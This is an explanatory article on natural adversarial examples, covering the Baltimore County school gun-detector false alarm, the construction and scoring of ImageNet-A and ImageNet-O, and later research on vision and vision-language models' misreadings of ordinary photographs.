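# Natural adversarial examples: how models misread ordinary data, and how such errors are found

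## What counts as a natural adversarial example

A natural adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sum, that nobody has tampered with and that people read correctly, but that a machine-learning model misreads in a repeatable way. Computer vision researchers coined the term by analogy with adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by deliberately altering an input. Researchers use the term in more than one sense, and which errors count depends on the sense used. A case from outside the laboratory illustrates the stakes and how hard it can be to classify a single error.

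### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The county's schools run their camera footage through a gun detector made by Omnilert, and the detector flagged him as possibly holding a firearm. Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the image, and a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that they verified it and passed it on within seconds because what it showed closely resembled a gun in someone's hand.

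Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what followed. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and two school safety managers and a police official reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7.17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's assigned officer, who called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7.23. According to Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, they pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found a crisp packet. Thirteen months later Allen and three of his friends sued the company, the county and several officials. They want damages and, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, an order that keeps the detector out of the county's schools until training and protocols improve.

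Much of what went wrong that evening happened between people, after the detector raised the alert. Public accounts of what caused the alert disagree. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and concluded, according to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, that the position and angle of the student's hand had set off the detector, not the bag. Neither explanation comes with a published analysis of the model, and Omnilert withheld the image, citing its privacy policy, so the public does not know what inside the detector produced the alert.

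### Some terms

A *classifier* is a model that gives an input one label from a fixed list, along with a number called its *confidence*. A typical image classifier divides 100 per cent among all the labels on its list. Confidence measures how highly the network scores one label relative to the others on the list, and a network can put 99 per cent on a label that is plainly wrong.

To get from an image's pixels to a label, the network computes a series of long lists of numbers, each of which is a *representation* of the image. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model has learned to detect and use, whether or not a person would use it. Examples include an edge at a certain angle, a furry texture, and a patch of green. A representation can hold more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that places an input in a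 space where similar inputs lie close together, so that a computer can find photographs similar to a given one.

Training adjusts a network until it labels the training data correctly, and the network can use any feature that helps. Cows in photographs tend to stand on grass, so green pasture predicts "cow" rather well, although it isn't what makes an animal a cow. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*. If the inspector general is right about the hand at Kenwood, the detector may have learned a shortcut by treating a certain grip as a sign of a gun, but nobody has shown that this happened. Shortcuts tend to fail under *distribution shift*, when the inputs a model receives in use differ in kind from its training data. For example, a model that relies on pasture to recognize cows may miss a cow on a beach.

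*Transfer* is the tendency of an input that fools one model to also fool models that weren't used to find it. A *vision-language model* works with both images and text. Some answer questions about an image in words. Others, such as OpenAI's CLIP, score how well an image matches a piece of text, and can be used as classifiers if they are given the candidate labels as text.

### The artificial kind, for contrast

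The standard adversarial example begins with an image *x* that a network classifies correctly as *y*. The attacker holds the network's parameters θ fixed and calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the loss *J*, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount *w* in the direction that increases the loss. This change, called the *perturbation*, is η = *w* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*)). The attacker searches for the smallest *w* at which the network no longer classifies *x* + η as *y*. The two images look identical to a person because each pixel changes too little to see, but the shifts all push the output the same way and their effects add up. Such an image hardly ever occurs by accident, because finding a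 harmful pattern of changes among an enormous number of harmless ones takes a calculation on some model.

### Three definitions

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to photographs that fool a network without being altered. The researchers took photographs from the web and selected those that a widely used image classifier got wrong. Their main collection, ImageNet-A, has served as a test set since. To count as a natural adversarial example in this sense, a picture must be one that a model has failed on and that a person has then checked is clear. The researchers used 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious error. By their standard, mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is egregious, but confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier is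 not.

A more general definition leaves out the procedure. Let *R* be the set of realistic inputs, *O*(*x*) the true label of an input *x*, as a reliable human judge would give it, and *F*(*x*) the output of the model. The natural adversarial examples of *F* are then the set {*x* ∈ *R* : *O*(*x*) ≠ *F*(*x*)}. This definition includes errors that nobody has found yet, which matters if the question is how to find them. The set depends on the model, so retraining *F* removes some inputs and adds others. The difficulty is in specifying *R* and *O*, because someone has to decide which inputs count as realistic (a photograph certainly, a convincing picture from an image generator perhaps) and whose labels count as true.

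The third definition is the oldest of those considered here and differs from the others. It comes from *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2016), which counts a misclassified image as a natural adversarial image only if some perturbation too small to notice would correct the classification. This reverses the usual attack, which looks for a tiny change that makes a correct classification wrong. To decide whether a perturbation was too small to notice, Rozsa and colleagues aligned the original and altered images and compared their structure using a similarity score with a fixed cut-off.

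They tried this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces with labels for 40 attributes such as "Young", "Wavy Hair" and "Big Nose". For each attribute they trained a separate network to answer yes or no. They then took 1,000 random images from the training set and, when a network misclassified one, followed the gradient of the network's score to search for a small change that would correct the answer. Nearly 73 per cent of the misclassified images could be corrected this way and so qualified as natural adversarial examples. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the same method could overturn somewhat over a third of the correct answers, so errors lay closer to the boundary between yes and no than correct answers did.

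Rozsa and colleagues expected further training to correct errors so close to the decision boundary, since a small adjustment of the parameters should have been enough. After two passes through the training data, they found 2,918 natural adversarial cases across all the attributes, counting each pairing of an image and a network as one case. When training ended, 1,639 of those cases, more than half, were still natural adversarial, even though the network in each case had trained on the image with the correct label. The researchers found this surprising and offered no explanation.

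The general set contains all realistic inputs that the model gets wrong, and the other two definitions each select part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues select the failures that are gross, clear to people and already found. The 2016 definition selects those that lie within an invisible distance of a right answer. The two selections can overlap, because a small perturbation is sometimes enough to overturn even a confident answer, but neither implies the other. If a network calls a Persian cat a candle and keeps doing so under any small change to its pixels, the image fits the first selection but not the second. A face that falls just on the wrong side of "Big Nose" may pass the 2016 test while showing very little about the network, since people might disagree about the nose. The 2016 test really measures where the model's decision boundary runs. The selection by Hendrycks and colleagues is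 more useful for errors that surprise people, though the general set also includes errors that it misses.

### Neighbouring cases that do not belong

When a model's output differs from the recorded label, the error may be in the label. The photographs in ImageNet-A came from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where members of the public supply the labels and tags. A filter that keeps every image on which the classifier and label disagree will therefore collect mislabelled images along with misclassified ones, and only a human check can separate them. In the notation above, the recorded label is an estimate of *O*(*x*), while the definition concerns *O*(*x*) itself. The definition is hard to apply to CelebA's "Attractive" attribute, because it is doubtful that a true label exists.

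Ambiguous images are a separate problem. A large share of photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier that outputs "bee" for a picture labelled "honeycomb" may have identified another object in the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped classes that tend to appear together, including that pair, and had graduate students memorise the class list so they could discard any picture with two right answers. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students classify the finished set with about 90 per cent accuracy, which means that people misread roughly one picture in ten.

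Artificially corrupted images are easier to rule out. Earlier robustness tests used algorithms to degrade ordinary photographs, in 75 ways in the best-known case. The degraded images are not attacks, since nobody computes the damage to suit a particular network, but they are not natural either. A photograph of a street in fog can be a natural adversarial example, but not one taken on a clear day with fog added by software.

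Some errors involve objects of a kind the model never learned. A classifier whose list of labels includes triceratops but not *Tyrannosaurus rex* has no correct label for a picture of the latter, so the best it can do is give every label low confidence. Often it gives one label high confidence instead. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second collection, ImageNet-O, from pictures of unlearned classes that a classifier had confidently given a familiar label, and they count these as natural adversarial examples too. They have some reason to, as the pictures are unmodified and the confidence is misplaced. But a model that labels a cat as a candle has failed to recognise something it had every chance to learn, whereas a model that confidently labels the tyrannosaur has failed to notice that nothing on its list fits. The narrower usage, which covers only cases where a right answer was available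 and the model missed it, is clearer because it keeps these two failures separate.

### Is "adversarial" the right word?

The term "natural adversarial example" is open to an obvious objection. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Goodfellow's definition of adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", but nobody designed the Persian cat. They answer that real images can also be *chosen* adversarially, which is reasonable for their own collection because people selected its images. The term fits less well when errors simply happen, as at Kenwood, where no one was choosing anything and "adversarial" applies only as a metaphor.

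The more serious complaint is that the general definition makes "natural adversarial example" mean no more than "mistake". It covers every realistic input with *O*(*x*) ≠ *F*(*x*). Ordinary classifiers get 90 per cent or more of the usual photographs right on the 200 classes that ImageNet-A covers, so up to a tenth of a routine test set would qualify.

That is true, but some mistakes have properties that others lack. The first one people mention is high confidence. A system can refer doubtful cases to a person, which limits the harm from low-confidence errors, but this safeguard misses errors made with high confidence. Even so, a natural adversarial example does not always have to be a high-confidence error. ImageNet-A excludes any picture for which the filtering models gave the correct label a probability above 15 per cent. This rule removes near misses but does not require the model to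 be sure of any one wrong label. Only ImageNet-O requires high confidence in the wrong answer.

Repeatability here means that similar inputs lead to the same mistake. Running the same file again proves nothing, because a fixed network returns the same output every time. Certain confusions, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, turned up so often among the failures for ImageNet-A that the number of each had to be capped. Mistakes that recur like this have a cause that one can hope to find.

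Transfer, when an example that fools one model also fools others, matters most. If errors were accidents of a single training run, a second network would misclassify different pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the photographs they had selected with one type of network also fooled every other family of model they tested. Perturbed images, according to earlier work they cite, mostly transfer only within the family of the model they were made for. The models that shared the natural errors had largely been trained on the same photographs, so the common training data could explain the common mistakes as well as a deeper weakness could. Transfer is also not guaranteed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work on text in which the errors of one language model, BERT, did not reliably transfer to the weaker GPT-1.

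None of these properties has an agreed threshold, so some cases are clear and others, like the Kenwood alert, are borderline. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the students' lawyers allege that the alert had a confidence of 90 per cent, which would make it a confident error. They also allege that the three officials who cancelled it recognised a bag of crisps. But Omnilert's reviewers had taken the same object for a gun, and the company's spokesman said afterwards that it still looked like one to most people. Allen, who saw the picture, said that it looked like a bag of chips. If the spokesman is right, the detector made a mistake that people also make, and the alert is not a natural adversarial example.

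False alarms were routine. The Baltimore Banner reported that, according to the inspector general, fewer than 1 per cent of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that it builds the detector to send anything that could be a firearm to human review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A detector with that setting will flag many harmless objects even if it has no particular blind spot, so one more false alarm is weak evidence of one. Finding out whether this alert was different would require showing the picture to people who do not know the story, and running it and similar pictures through the detector and its competitors. The company has not released the image needed for these tests.

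## Filtering photographs for a classifier's errors

Researchers cannot tell from one misread picture, such as the one from Kenwood, whether a model has a blind spot. They need many, which they can collect by adversarial filtering. They run a model over a large pool of ordinary inputs and keep only the ones it gets wrong. Language researchers were already using the technique, mostly to remove the easiest test questions, when Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed photographs of middling difficulty, keeping only the hardest.

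### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across an image. They chose it because it was widely used. Before collecting any photographs, they excluded classes that tend to appear together, rare classes, things whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as the iPod), vague categories such as "spiral", and places such as "valley" that are usually in the background. They then built ImageNet-A in four steps, and the counts for dragonflies show how much each step removed.

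1. The researchers downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had labelled or tagged with a class name. iNaturalist gave them 81,413 dragonflies.
2. Two ResNet-50s examined every photograph. One had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and then again on the chosen 200. The other had trained on all 1,000, and the researchers ignored its scores for the remaining 800. Each network saw ten crops of the picture, and if either labelled any crop correctly, the researchers deleted the picture. They also deleted it if either network gave the true class more than 15 per cent. This left 8,925 dragonflies.
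3. They allowed each confusion, meaning one true class paired with one wrong label, to appear at most 15 times. This left 1,452 dragonflies, which must therefore have collected at least 97 different wrong labels.
4. They went through the shortlist by hand for clear pictures with a single right answer, and kept 80.

About one in a thousand downloaded photographs survived the filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues note that they could have picked hundreds more dragonflies with more time, so the count of 80 reflects how long people could spend looking, not how often the network failed. The cap gives the set variety, as intended, but it also means that a common confusion gets no more photographs than a fairly rare one.

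The 200 classes yielded 7,500 photographs in total. ImageNet's own test set was too small to supply them, since some classes would have had no images left after the second step. The photographs also differ in kind from ImageNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as a network represents them and is near zero when the collections match. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore reflects both unusual photographs and the deliberate selection of ones that a network failed on. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, also calls the photographs "hard-negative examples", a plainer name that doesn't imply an attacker.

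### ImageNet-O and its measure

The companion set, ImageNet-O, tests whether a model can detect that an object is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with some 22,000 categories, and removed all images in the usual 1,000 classes. From the rest, they selected by hand 2,000 clear pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. Earlier tests had used close-ups of textures, photographs of scenes or synthetic blobs as unfamiliar images. A model can often distinguish those from ordinary photographs by their fine-grained statistics, without using any information about the object. The ImageNet-O pictures came from the same collecting effort as ImageNet, so they differ from familiar ones mainly in what they show.

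This set tests whether a model is less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about familiar ones. Accuracy makes no sense here, because no label on the list is right for the unfamiliar pictures. Each picture gets an anomaly score, which is the negative of the model's highest confidence in any label. The researchers mix the 2,000 unfamiliar pictures with ImageNet's validation pictures of 200 familiar classes and rank them all from most to least anomalous. At any point down the ranking, *precision* is the share of pictures so far that are unfamiliar, and *recall* is the share of all unfamiliar pictures found so far. The model's score is the area under the curve of precision against recall (AUPR). A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so 2,000 of the 12,000 pictures are unfamiliar, and a random ranking scores about 16.67 per cent.

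ResNet-50 scored 16.2 per cent, slightly worse than chance. This was almost guaranteed, because the pictures were chosen for making a ResNet-50 confident. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network whose layers are connected differently, was not used in the selection and scored 16.1 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues tried three other ways of scoring unfamiliarity, but none helped much. They warn that the set becomes trivial for any model trained on ImageNet-22K, because its objects are then no longer unfamiliar.

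### What helped and what did not

DenseNet-121 classifies about 2 per cent of ImageNet-A images correctly, while people classify about 90 per cent correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues then tried to raise the score, mostly using a newly trained ResNet-50 as the baseline. These are the main results from the paper's final version, published in 2021.

| Model or change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
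| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| with prior training on photographs of scenes | 1.56% |
| with textures transferred from art | 2.30% |
| with CutMix | 7.3% |
| with prior training on ten times more labelled images | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 (same design, three times as many layers) | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Adversarial training, the best-known defence against artificial adversarial examples, makes a network less sensitive to tiny perturbations. With it, the network classified about 37 fewer of the 7,500 photographs correctly. That loss is too small to conclude much from, but the training clearly did not help against natural adversarial examples. Repainting the training images in the textures of artworks had greatly improved resistance to algorithmic blur and noise, but it raised accuracy on these photographs by only 0.13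 of a percentage point. CutMix, which pastes a region of one training image into another, did best among the methods that alter the training images, but the network still misclassified more than nine in ten photographs.

More training data helped somewhat. A ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times the usual number, scored 11.41 per cent. Changing the network's design helped more. Res2Net, which rearranges each block of a ResNet, raised the 50-layer version's score from 2.17 to 14.59 per cent without extra data. DeiT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other instead of sliding detectors across the image. Part of its lead may come from its training, which included Mixup, a method of blending training images that had added about 4 points to a ResNet's score when used alone.

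Hendrycks and colleagues trained the baseline further on 80 per cent of ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20 per cent. It scored below 2 per cent, even though it had trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of failure. This may be because 30 pictures per class were too few, or because the errors have many separate causes, so that correcting one does little to correct the others.

### Why transfer is the central finding

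The filter's own two networks fail on every picture by design, so only the failures of other networks are informative. If classifiers made their mistakes independently, DenseNet-121 should have scored near its usual 90 per cent on the pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, or somewhat lower because the photographs are unusual. It scored 2 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing among the 200 labels.

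The paper lists results for many models, and DeiT's is more informative than AlexNet's. AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, scored 1.77 per cent, but a weak network would misclassify many difficult photographs whoever had chosen them. DeiT has no convolutions and beats ResNet-50 by a wide margin, yet it still misclassified more than 70 per cent of the set, so the weakness these models share is not specific to convolutional networks.

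Their common training data remains a possible cause. In their one test of this, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a large collection of scenes and then on ImageNet, because other researchers had argued that networks trained on scenes develop different internal detectors. It scored 1.56 per cent, below the baseline. But the test does little to rule out the training data, because the second stage of training, on ImageNet, may have overwritten what the network learned from the scenes.

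### How to read a score on a filtered set

Suppose two classifiers each get 90 per cent of photographs right and make their mistakes independently. If researchers keep only the photographs that the first gets wrong, it will score 0 per cent on that set and the second will score 90. Filtering with the second classifier instead would reverse the scores. Neither set would show which classifier is better, and each would make the one used for filtering look far less accurate than it is.

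Real classifiers share many of their errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. DeiT-base beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A by 26 points. Some of that gap is presumably because DeiT is a better model, and some may be only because it resembles the filter less than another ResNet does. Filtering a new pool with DeiT and testing ResNet-50 on the remaining photographs would help separate the two explanations, but Hendrycks and colleagues filtered with ResNet-50 alone. Their comparisons between ResNets with different training are more reliable than those between designs, since a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and one trained without it are about equally similar to the filter.

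These scores also cannot be converted into an error rate, because that requires a random sample of the pictures a model is used on, and filtering deliberately selects pictures the model gets wrong. Nor does the share of pictures that pass the filter give an error rate. For dragonflies, 8,925 pictures, or 11 per cent of the downloads, passed the automatic filter for ResNet-50. That figure is inflated by pictures that were mislabelled or showed no clear dragonfly. It also leaves out some pictures that ResNet-50 would have got wrong in an ordinary test with one look at each picture, because the filter removed them when one crop in twenty was classified correctly.

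### Where the scores stand now

The best image models have since matched the accuracy of the people who built the set. Most of them are *encoders*, networks that turn an image into an embedding for other systems to use. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of CLIP-like models from Meta, reports 92.6 per cent on ImageNet-A for the largest model. Google's comparable model, SigLIP 2, gets 90.5 per cent in the same comparison. Both models were tested *zero-shot*, which means they matched each photograph against the class names as text, with no training on ImageNet's labels. The Meta model's lead of about two points over people means little, because the human figure is a rough estimate and some of the pictures the model still gets wrong are probably ambiguous or mislabelled.

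Small models still score far lower on ImageNet-A. The smallest Perception Encoder was trained on the same 5.4 billion captioned images as the largest, but its image encoder has about a twentieth of the parameters and takes smaller images as input. It scores 62.4 per cent, compared with 45.1 for the original SigLIP at that size. The smallest and largest Perception Encoders are 30 points apart on ImageNet-A but only 7 apart on the ordinary ImageNet test, where they score 78.4 and 85.4 per cent. The largest does better on ImageNet-A than on the ordinary test because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, which are hard to confuse, while the ordinary test has 1,000, many of them near-identical.

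Some of this progress came from routine changes to training. The Perception Encoder team raised the size of the images in the last stage of training from 224 to 336 pixels a side while holding the total computation fixed. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ordinary ImageNet and by an average of 1.4 points over six tests that include ImageNet-A. A short final round of training on 22 million captioned videos added 1.4 points on ImageNet-A.

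*DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder trained on images alone, with no labels or captions. The researchers froze the encoder and used ImageNet's standard training set to train a *linear probe* on top, a single layer that converts embeddings into class labels. The combination scored 86.9 per cent on ImageNet-A. So learning the labels from ImageNet's photographs does not by itself produce the old failures, provided that the underlying representation was learned from broader data. Learning without labels does not guarantee a high score either. In the same study, a linear probe on Franca, another encoder trained without labels, scored only 56.5 per cent on ImageNet-A, despite scoring 84.8 on the ordinary test, where DINOv3 scored 88.4. The encoders differ in size and method as well as data, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

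The high scores may also be inflated because ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, and current encoders train on billions of images from the public web, possibly including some of the test pictures. Even without such overlap, the photographs were chosen years ago because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so they are not a collection of current encoders' errors. Finding the errors of the largest Perception Encoder would take a new round of filtering with that encoder.

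Researchers still use both sets. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) includes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O in its tests of CLIP-style models. But newer collections are replacing them in tests of how well models detect unfamiliar images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tests detectors built on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on sets such as NINCO and SSB-hard.

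### An audit of 22 vision-language models

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026), Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues compared 22 vision-language models on several kinds of misleading image. Of their image sets, only ImageNet-A is natural in the sense used here. RTA-100 consists of 1,000 unedited photographs of objects to which somebody deliberately attached a misleading written label. For another set, they overlaid wrong class names digitally. The last set contains no photographs. A search procedure evolved prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" until the pictures an image generator made from them fooled a classifier.

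The audit tested six "robust" versions of CLIP, which other researchers had trained further to resist perturbations. They scored 34.17 per cent on ImageNet-A and 31.6 per cent on RTA-100, worse than standard CLIP on both, although they did about as well as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet pictures. SigLIP 2 did best on nearly all the sets.

The direction of the change agrees with the small loss that Hendrycks and colleagues saw when they put a ResNet-50 through adversarial training. Training against perturbations steadies a model's output around each picture, so that a small change no longer flips it, but an output that was wrong to begin with stays wrong. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why the robust versions got worse. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) covers two of the same training methods, TeCoA and FARE, and finds that models trained this way stay accurate on ImageNet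 but become less accurate elsewhere. Averaged over 16 datasets of unperturbed images, their accuracy and that of a similar method ranged from 49 to 56 per cent, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for a gentler approach developed by the paper's own researchers. The extra training may have reduced CLIP's general ability, including its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

Jia and colleagues also tested the models on outlining objects and on answering questions about images. Natural and artificial traps hurt performance there too, but these results are weaker evidence for ImageNet-A. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for the ImageNet-A photographs, and an automatic tool drew the reference outlines. When a model disagreed with an answer or outline, the reference may have been wrong. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly tested frozen encoders with small add-ons for each task, and a complete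 system may behave differently.

### NaturalBench: pictures and questions in pairs

A model that answers questions in words can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, and it can also be right for bad reasons. *NaturalBench* (2024) shows how common it was in earlier tests for a model to be able to do this. In one well-known test, the answer to whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting is yes 97.5 per cent of the time. Another includes the question of whether the African elephant is the smallest or largest land animal, which can be answered without a picture. The NaturalBench researchers trained GPT-3.5, a language model that could not see the pictures, on half the questions from each of six such tests. On the other half, it sometimes matched a model that had trained with the pictures.

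To fix this, they gave every question two images with opposite answers, and every image two questions with opposite answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to a question for both images, so it must get one wrong.

To find suitable images, the researchers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions a model such as CLIP failed to match correctly. Let *S*(*i*, *t*) be the model's score for the match between an image *i* and a caption *t*. For photographs *i*₀ and *i*₁ with captions *t*₀ and *t*₁, the model matches the pair correctly if *S*(*i*₀, *t*₀) and *S*(*i*₁, *t*₁) are both higher than *S*(*i*₀, *t*₁) and *S*(*i*₁, *t*₀). From Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the researchers gathered about 2,000 pairs that CLIP or a second model, BLIP-2, had mismatched, and annotators removed the roughly 800 in which one caption fitted both pictures. ChatGPT then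 read each pair of captions and wrote questions with different answers for the two images. Two people checked each question against the pictures and could mark it unanswerable. The researchers kept a question only if both people agreed on the answer. With photographs from a second source, the English part came to 7,600 combinations of image and question.

The strictest score, group accuracy, gives a point only when a model answers both questions correctly for both images. Random guessing scores 6.3 per cent, people score 92.1, and GPT-4o scored 39.6. A 2025 revision of the paper added Gemini 2.5 Pro at 47.3 per cent and OpenAI's o3 at 55.1. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures do not measure the best systems of late 2026.

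The gap between o3 and people looks larger in group accuracy than on single questions, where o3 scored 86.1 per cent and people 97.5. If four answers are each right 86.1 per cent of the time, independently, all four will be right 55 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly o3's group score. Weaker models score below the figure this calculation gives. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, got 68.9 per cent of single questions right, which should give a group score of about 22.5, but it scored 14.8. GPT-4o scored 39.6 against an expected 44.3. A model falls short when its errors are spread so that nearly every group contains one, which is what happens when it gives the same answer to both pictures. By this measure, o3 had almost stopped doing this.

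To test for this habit, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers, and shifted the cut-off within each group so that the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5 to 75.6 per cent, so the model had often detected the difference between the pictures even when its answer stayed the same. Some of the rise comes from the forced split itself, because a random guesser who knows that the answers split two and two gets all four right one time in six instead of one in sixteen. The adjustment also relies on information that no model has when a user asks about a single image.

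*NaturalBench* describes its questions as targeting no particular question-answering model, and its filtering did not use any such model's answers. But many of the models it tests, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP to encode images. If CLIP's embeddings fail to distinguish two photographs, a system built on a close relative of CLIP may well fail too. The test was therefore selected partly for weaknesses in these models' image encoders, so their scores carry some of the same bias as ResNet-50's on ImageNet-A.

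## How background, texture and framing mislead image models

An image classifier learns from whole photographs, each with a single label, and the training data doesn't show which pixels belong to the object. When the network trains on a photograph of a shovel standing in snow, one step raises the weight connecting feature *k* to "shovel" by an amount proportional to (1 − *p*) · *h*ₖ, where *p* is the probability the network currently gives to "shovel" and *h*ₖ is how strongly the feature is active in the picture. This happens whether the feature detects a blade, a handle or snow. Photographs of other classes lower that weight when the same feature is active in them, so a feature that appears everywhere ends up with no particular tie to shovels. Snow appears with shovels more often than with most other objects, so some of its weight remains.

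Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs for ImageNet-A and noticed several kinds of failure. Some involved an object's usual surroundings, with classifiers associating snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds, wood with nails, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. Other errors, including some of the dragonfly errors, seemed to come from colour and texture. In others the network overgeneralised a shape, mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and labelling bicycles and even circles as tricycles. The errors on a swimming alligator fitted none of these patterns. Its label changed erratically from frame to frame, and the wrong labels included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

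These observations do not prove that snow, for example, caused the error in a misread picture. Proving the cause requires an experiment that changes only one property of the picture and checks whether the model's label changes too. Most such experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used networks trained on ImageNet or on collections of similar size. They explain errors that the largest current encoders, which score above 90 per cent on ImageNet-A, mostly no longer make.

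### Cutting away the background

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined how backgrounds mislead image models. The researchers had noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and surrounded by clutter, or in odd places, such as stingrays out of the water. They first applied Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a label, to 100 random pictures. In about 70 per cent of the errors, the regions behind the wrong label did not overlap the object. One network labelled a stingray a volcano with 88 per cent confidence, largely because of what surrounded the fish.

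Li and colleagues next used an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds and labels the contents. They trained it on ImageNet photographs annotated with a box around the object. For each ImageNet-A picture, the detector proposed 20 regions, a separate classifier labelled each one, and the most confident label became the answer. The best classifier they tried was a version of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, trained on both ordinary and perturbed images. It scored 44.70 per cent on whole pictures and 53.95 per cent on the detector's regions. They knew of no higher score by a model trained on ImageNet alone.

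A detector can miss the object, so ten volunteers also cropped the pictures by hand. This raised the same classifier's accuracy to 59.63 per cent and ResNet-50's from 0 to 25.17 per cent. ResNet-50's accuracy could only rise, since the set consists of pictures it had misclassified. But selection explains little of the gain, because ResNeXt-50, a similar model that was not used to filter the pictures, improved almost as much, from 4.81 to 29.42 per cent. The volunteers also discarded 127 pictures that showed several kinds of object or that they could not recognise even when they knew the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance.

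Cropping removes background but also enlarges the object, because the crop is stretched to the network's usual input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed each group to ResNet-50 at a reduced resolution, so that objects stayed close to their original size in pixels. Accuracy was then 16.94 per cent, which suggests that about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlargement. This split is rough because ResNet-50 accepted only certain input sizes. Some objects still nearly doubled in size, which may account for part of the 16.94 per cent.

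Size mattered most for the smallest objects. In 868 of the pictures, the object's longer side spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, or at most 28 pixels of the network's 224-pixel input. When Li and colleagues doubled the resolution of those crops, accuracy rose from 7.60 to 27.53 per cent. Some of these failures are due less to shortcuts than to missing detail, since a shrunken picture may no longer contain what a person sees in the original.

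### A shark that stays an aeroplane

Object detectors learn from bounding boxes as well as labels, so they have less reason to rely on the background. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that detectors still make high-confidence errors. They ran EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on the 80 everyday categories of Microsoft's COCO collection, over a larger set of annotated photographs and looked for wrong detections with confidence above 80 per cent. This produced 43,860 candidate pictures. Five annotators checked each doubtful object and discarded any that were blurred, partly hidden or badly boxed, which left 7,934 pictures.

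The usual score for a detector is mean average precision, the area under its precision-recall curve averaged over the categories. EfficientDet-D7 scored 53.4 on ordinary COCO pictures and 13.6 on the new set. Much of that fall was guaranteed because the pictures were selected using the model's own errors. But Mask R-CNN, an older detector that was not used in the selection, also fell, from 37.9 to 15.2.

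Lau and colleagues then cut out the object that Mask R-CNN had detected most confidently in each picture and pasted it onto six new backgrounds, including a forest, a road and an underwater scene. On average, the detector's confidence hardly changed. This helps when the label is right, but it also means the detector fails to use an unlikely background as evidence against a wrong label. In one of their pictures, EfficientDet-D7 labelled a shark as an aeroplane despite the underwater setting.

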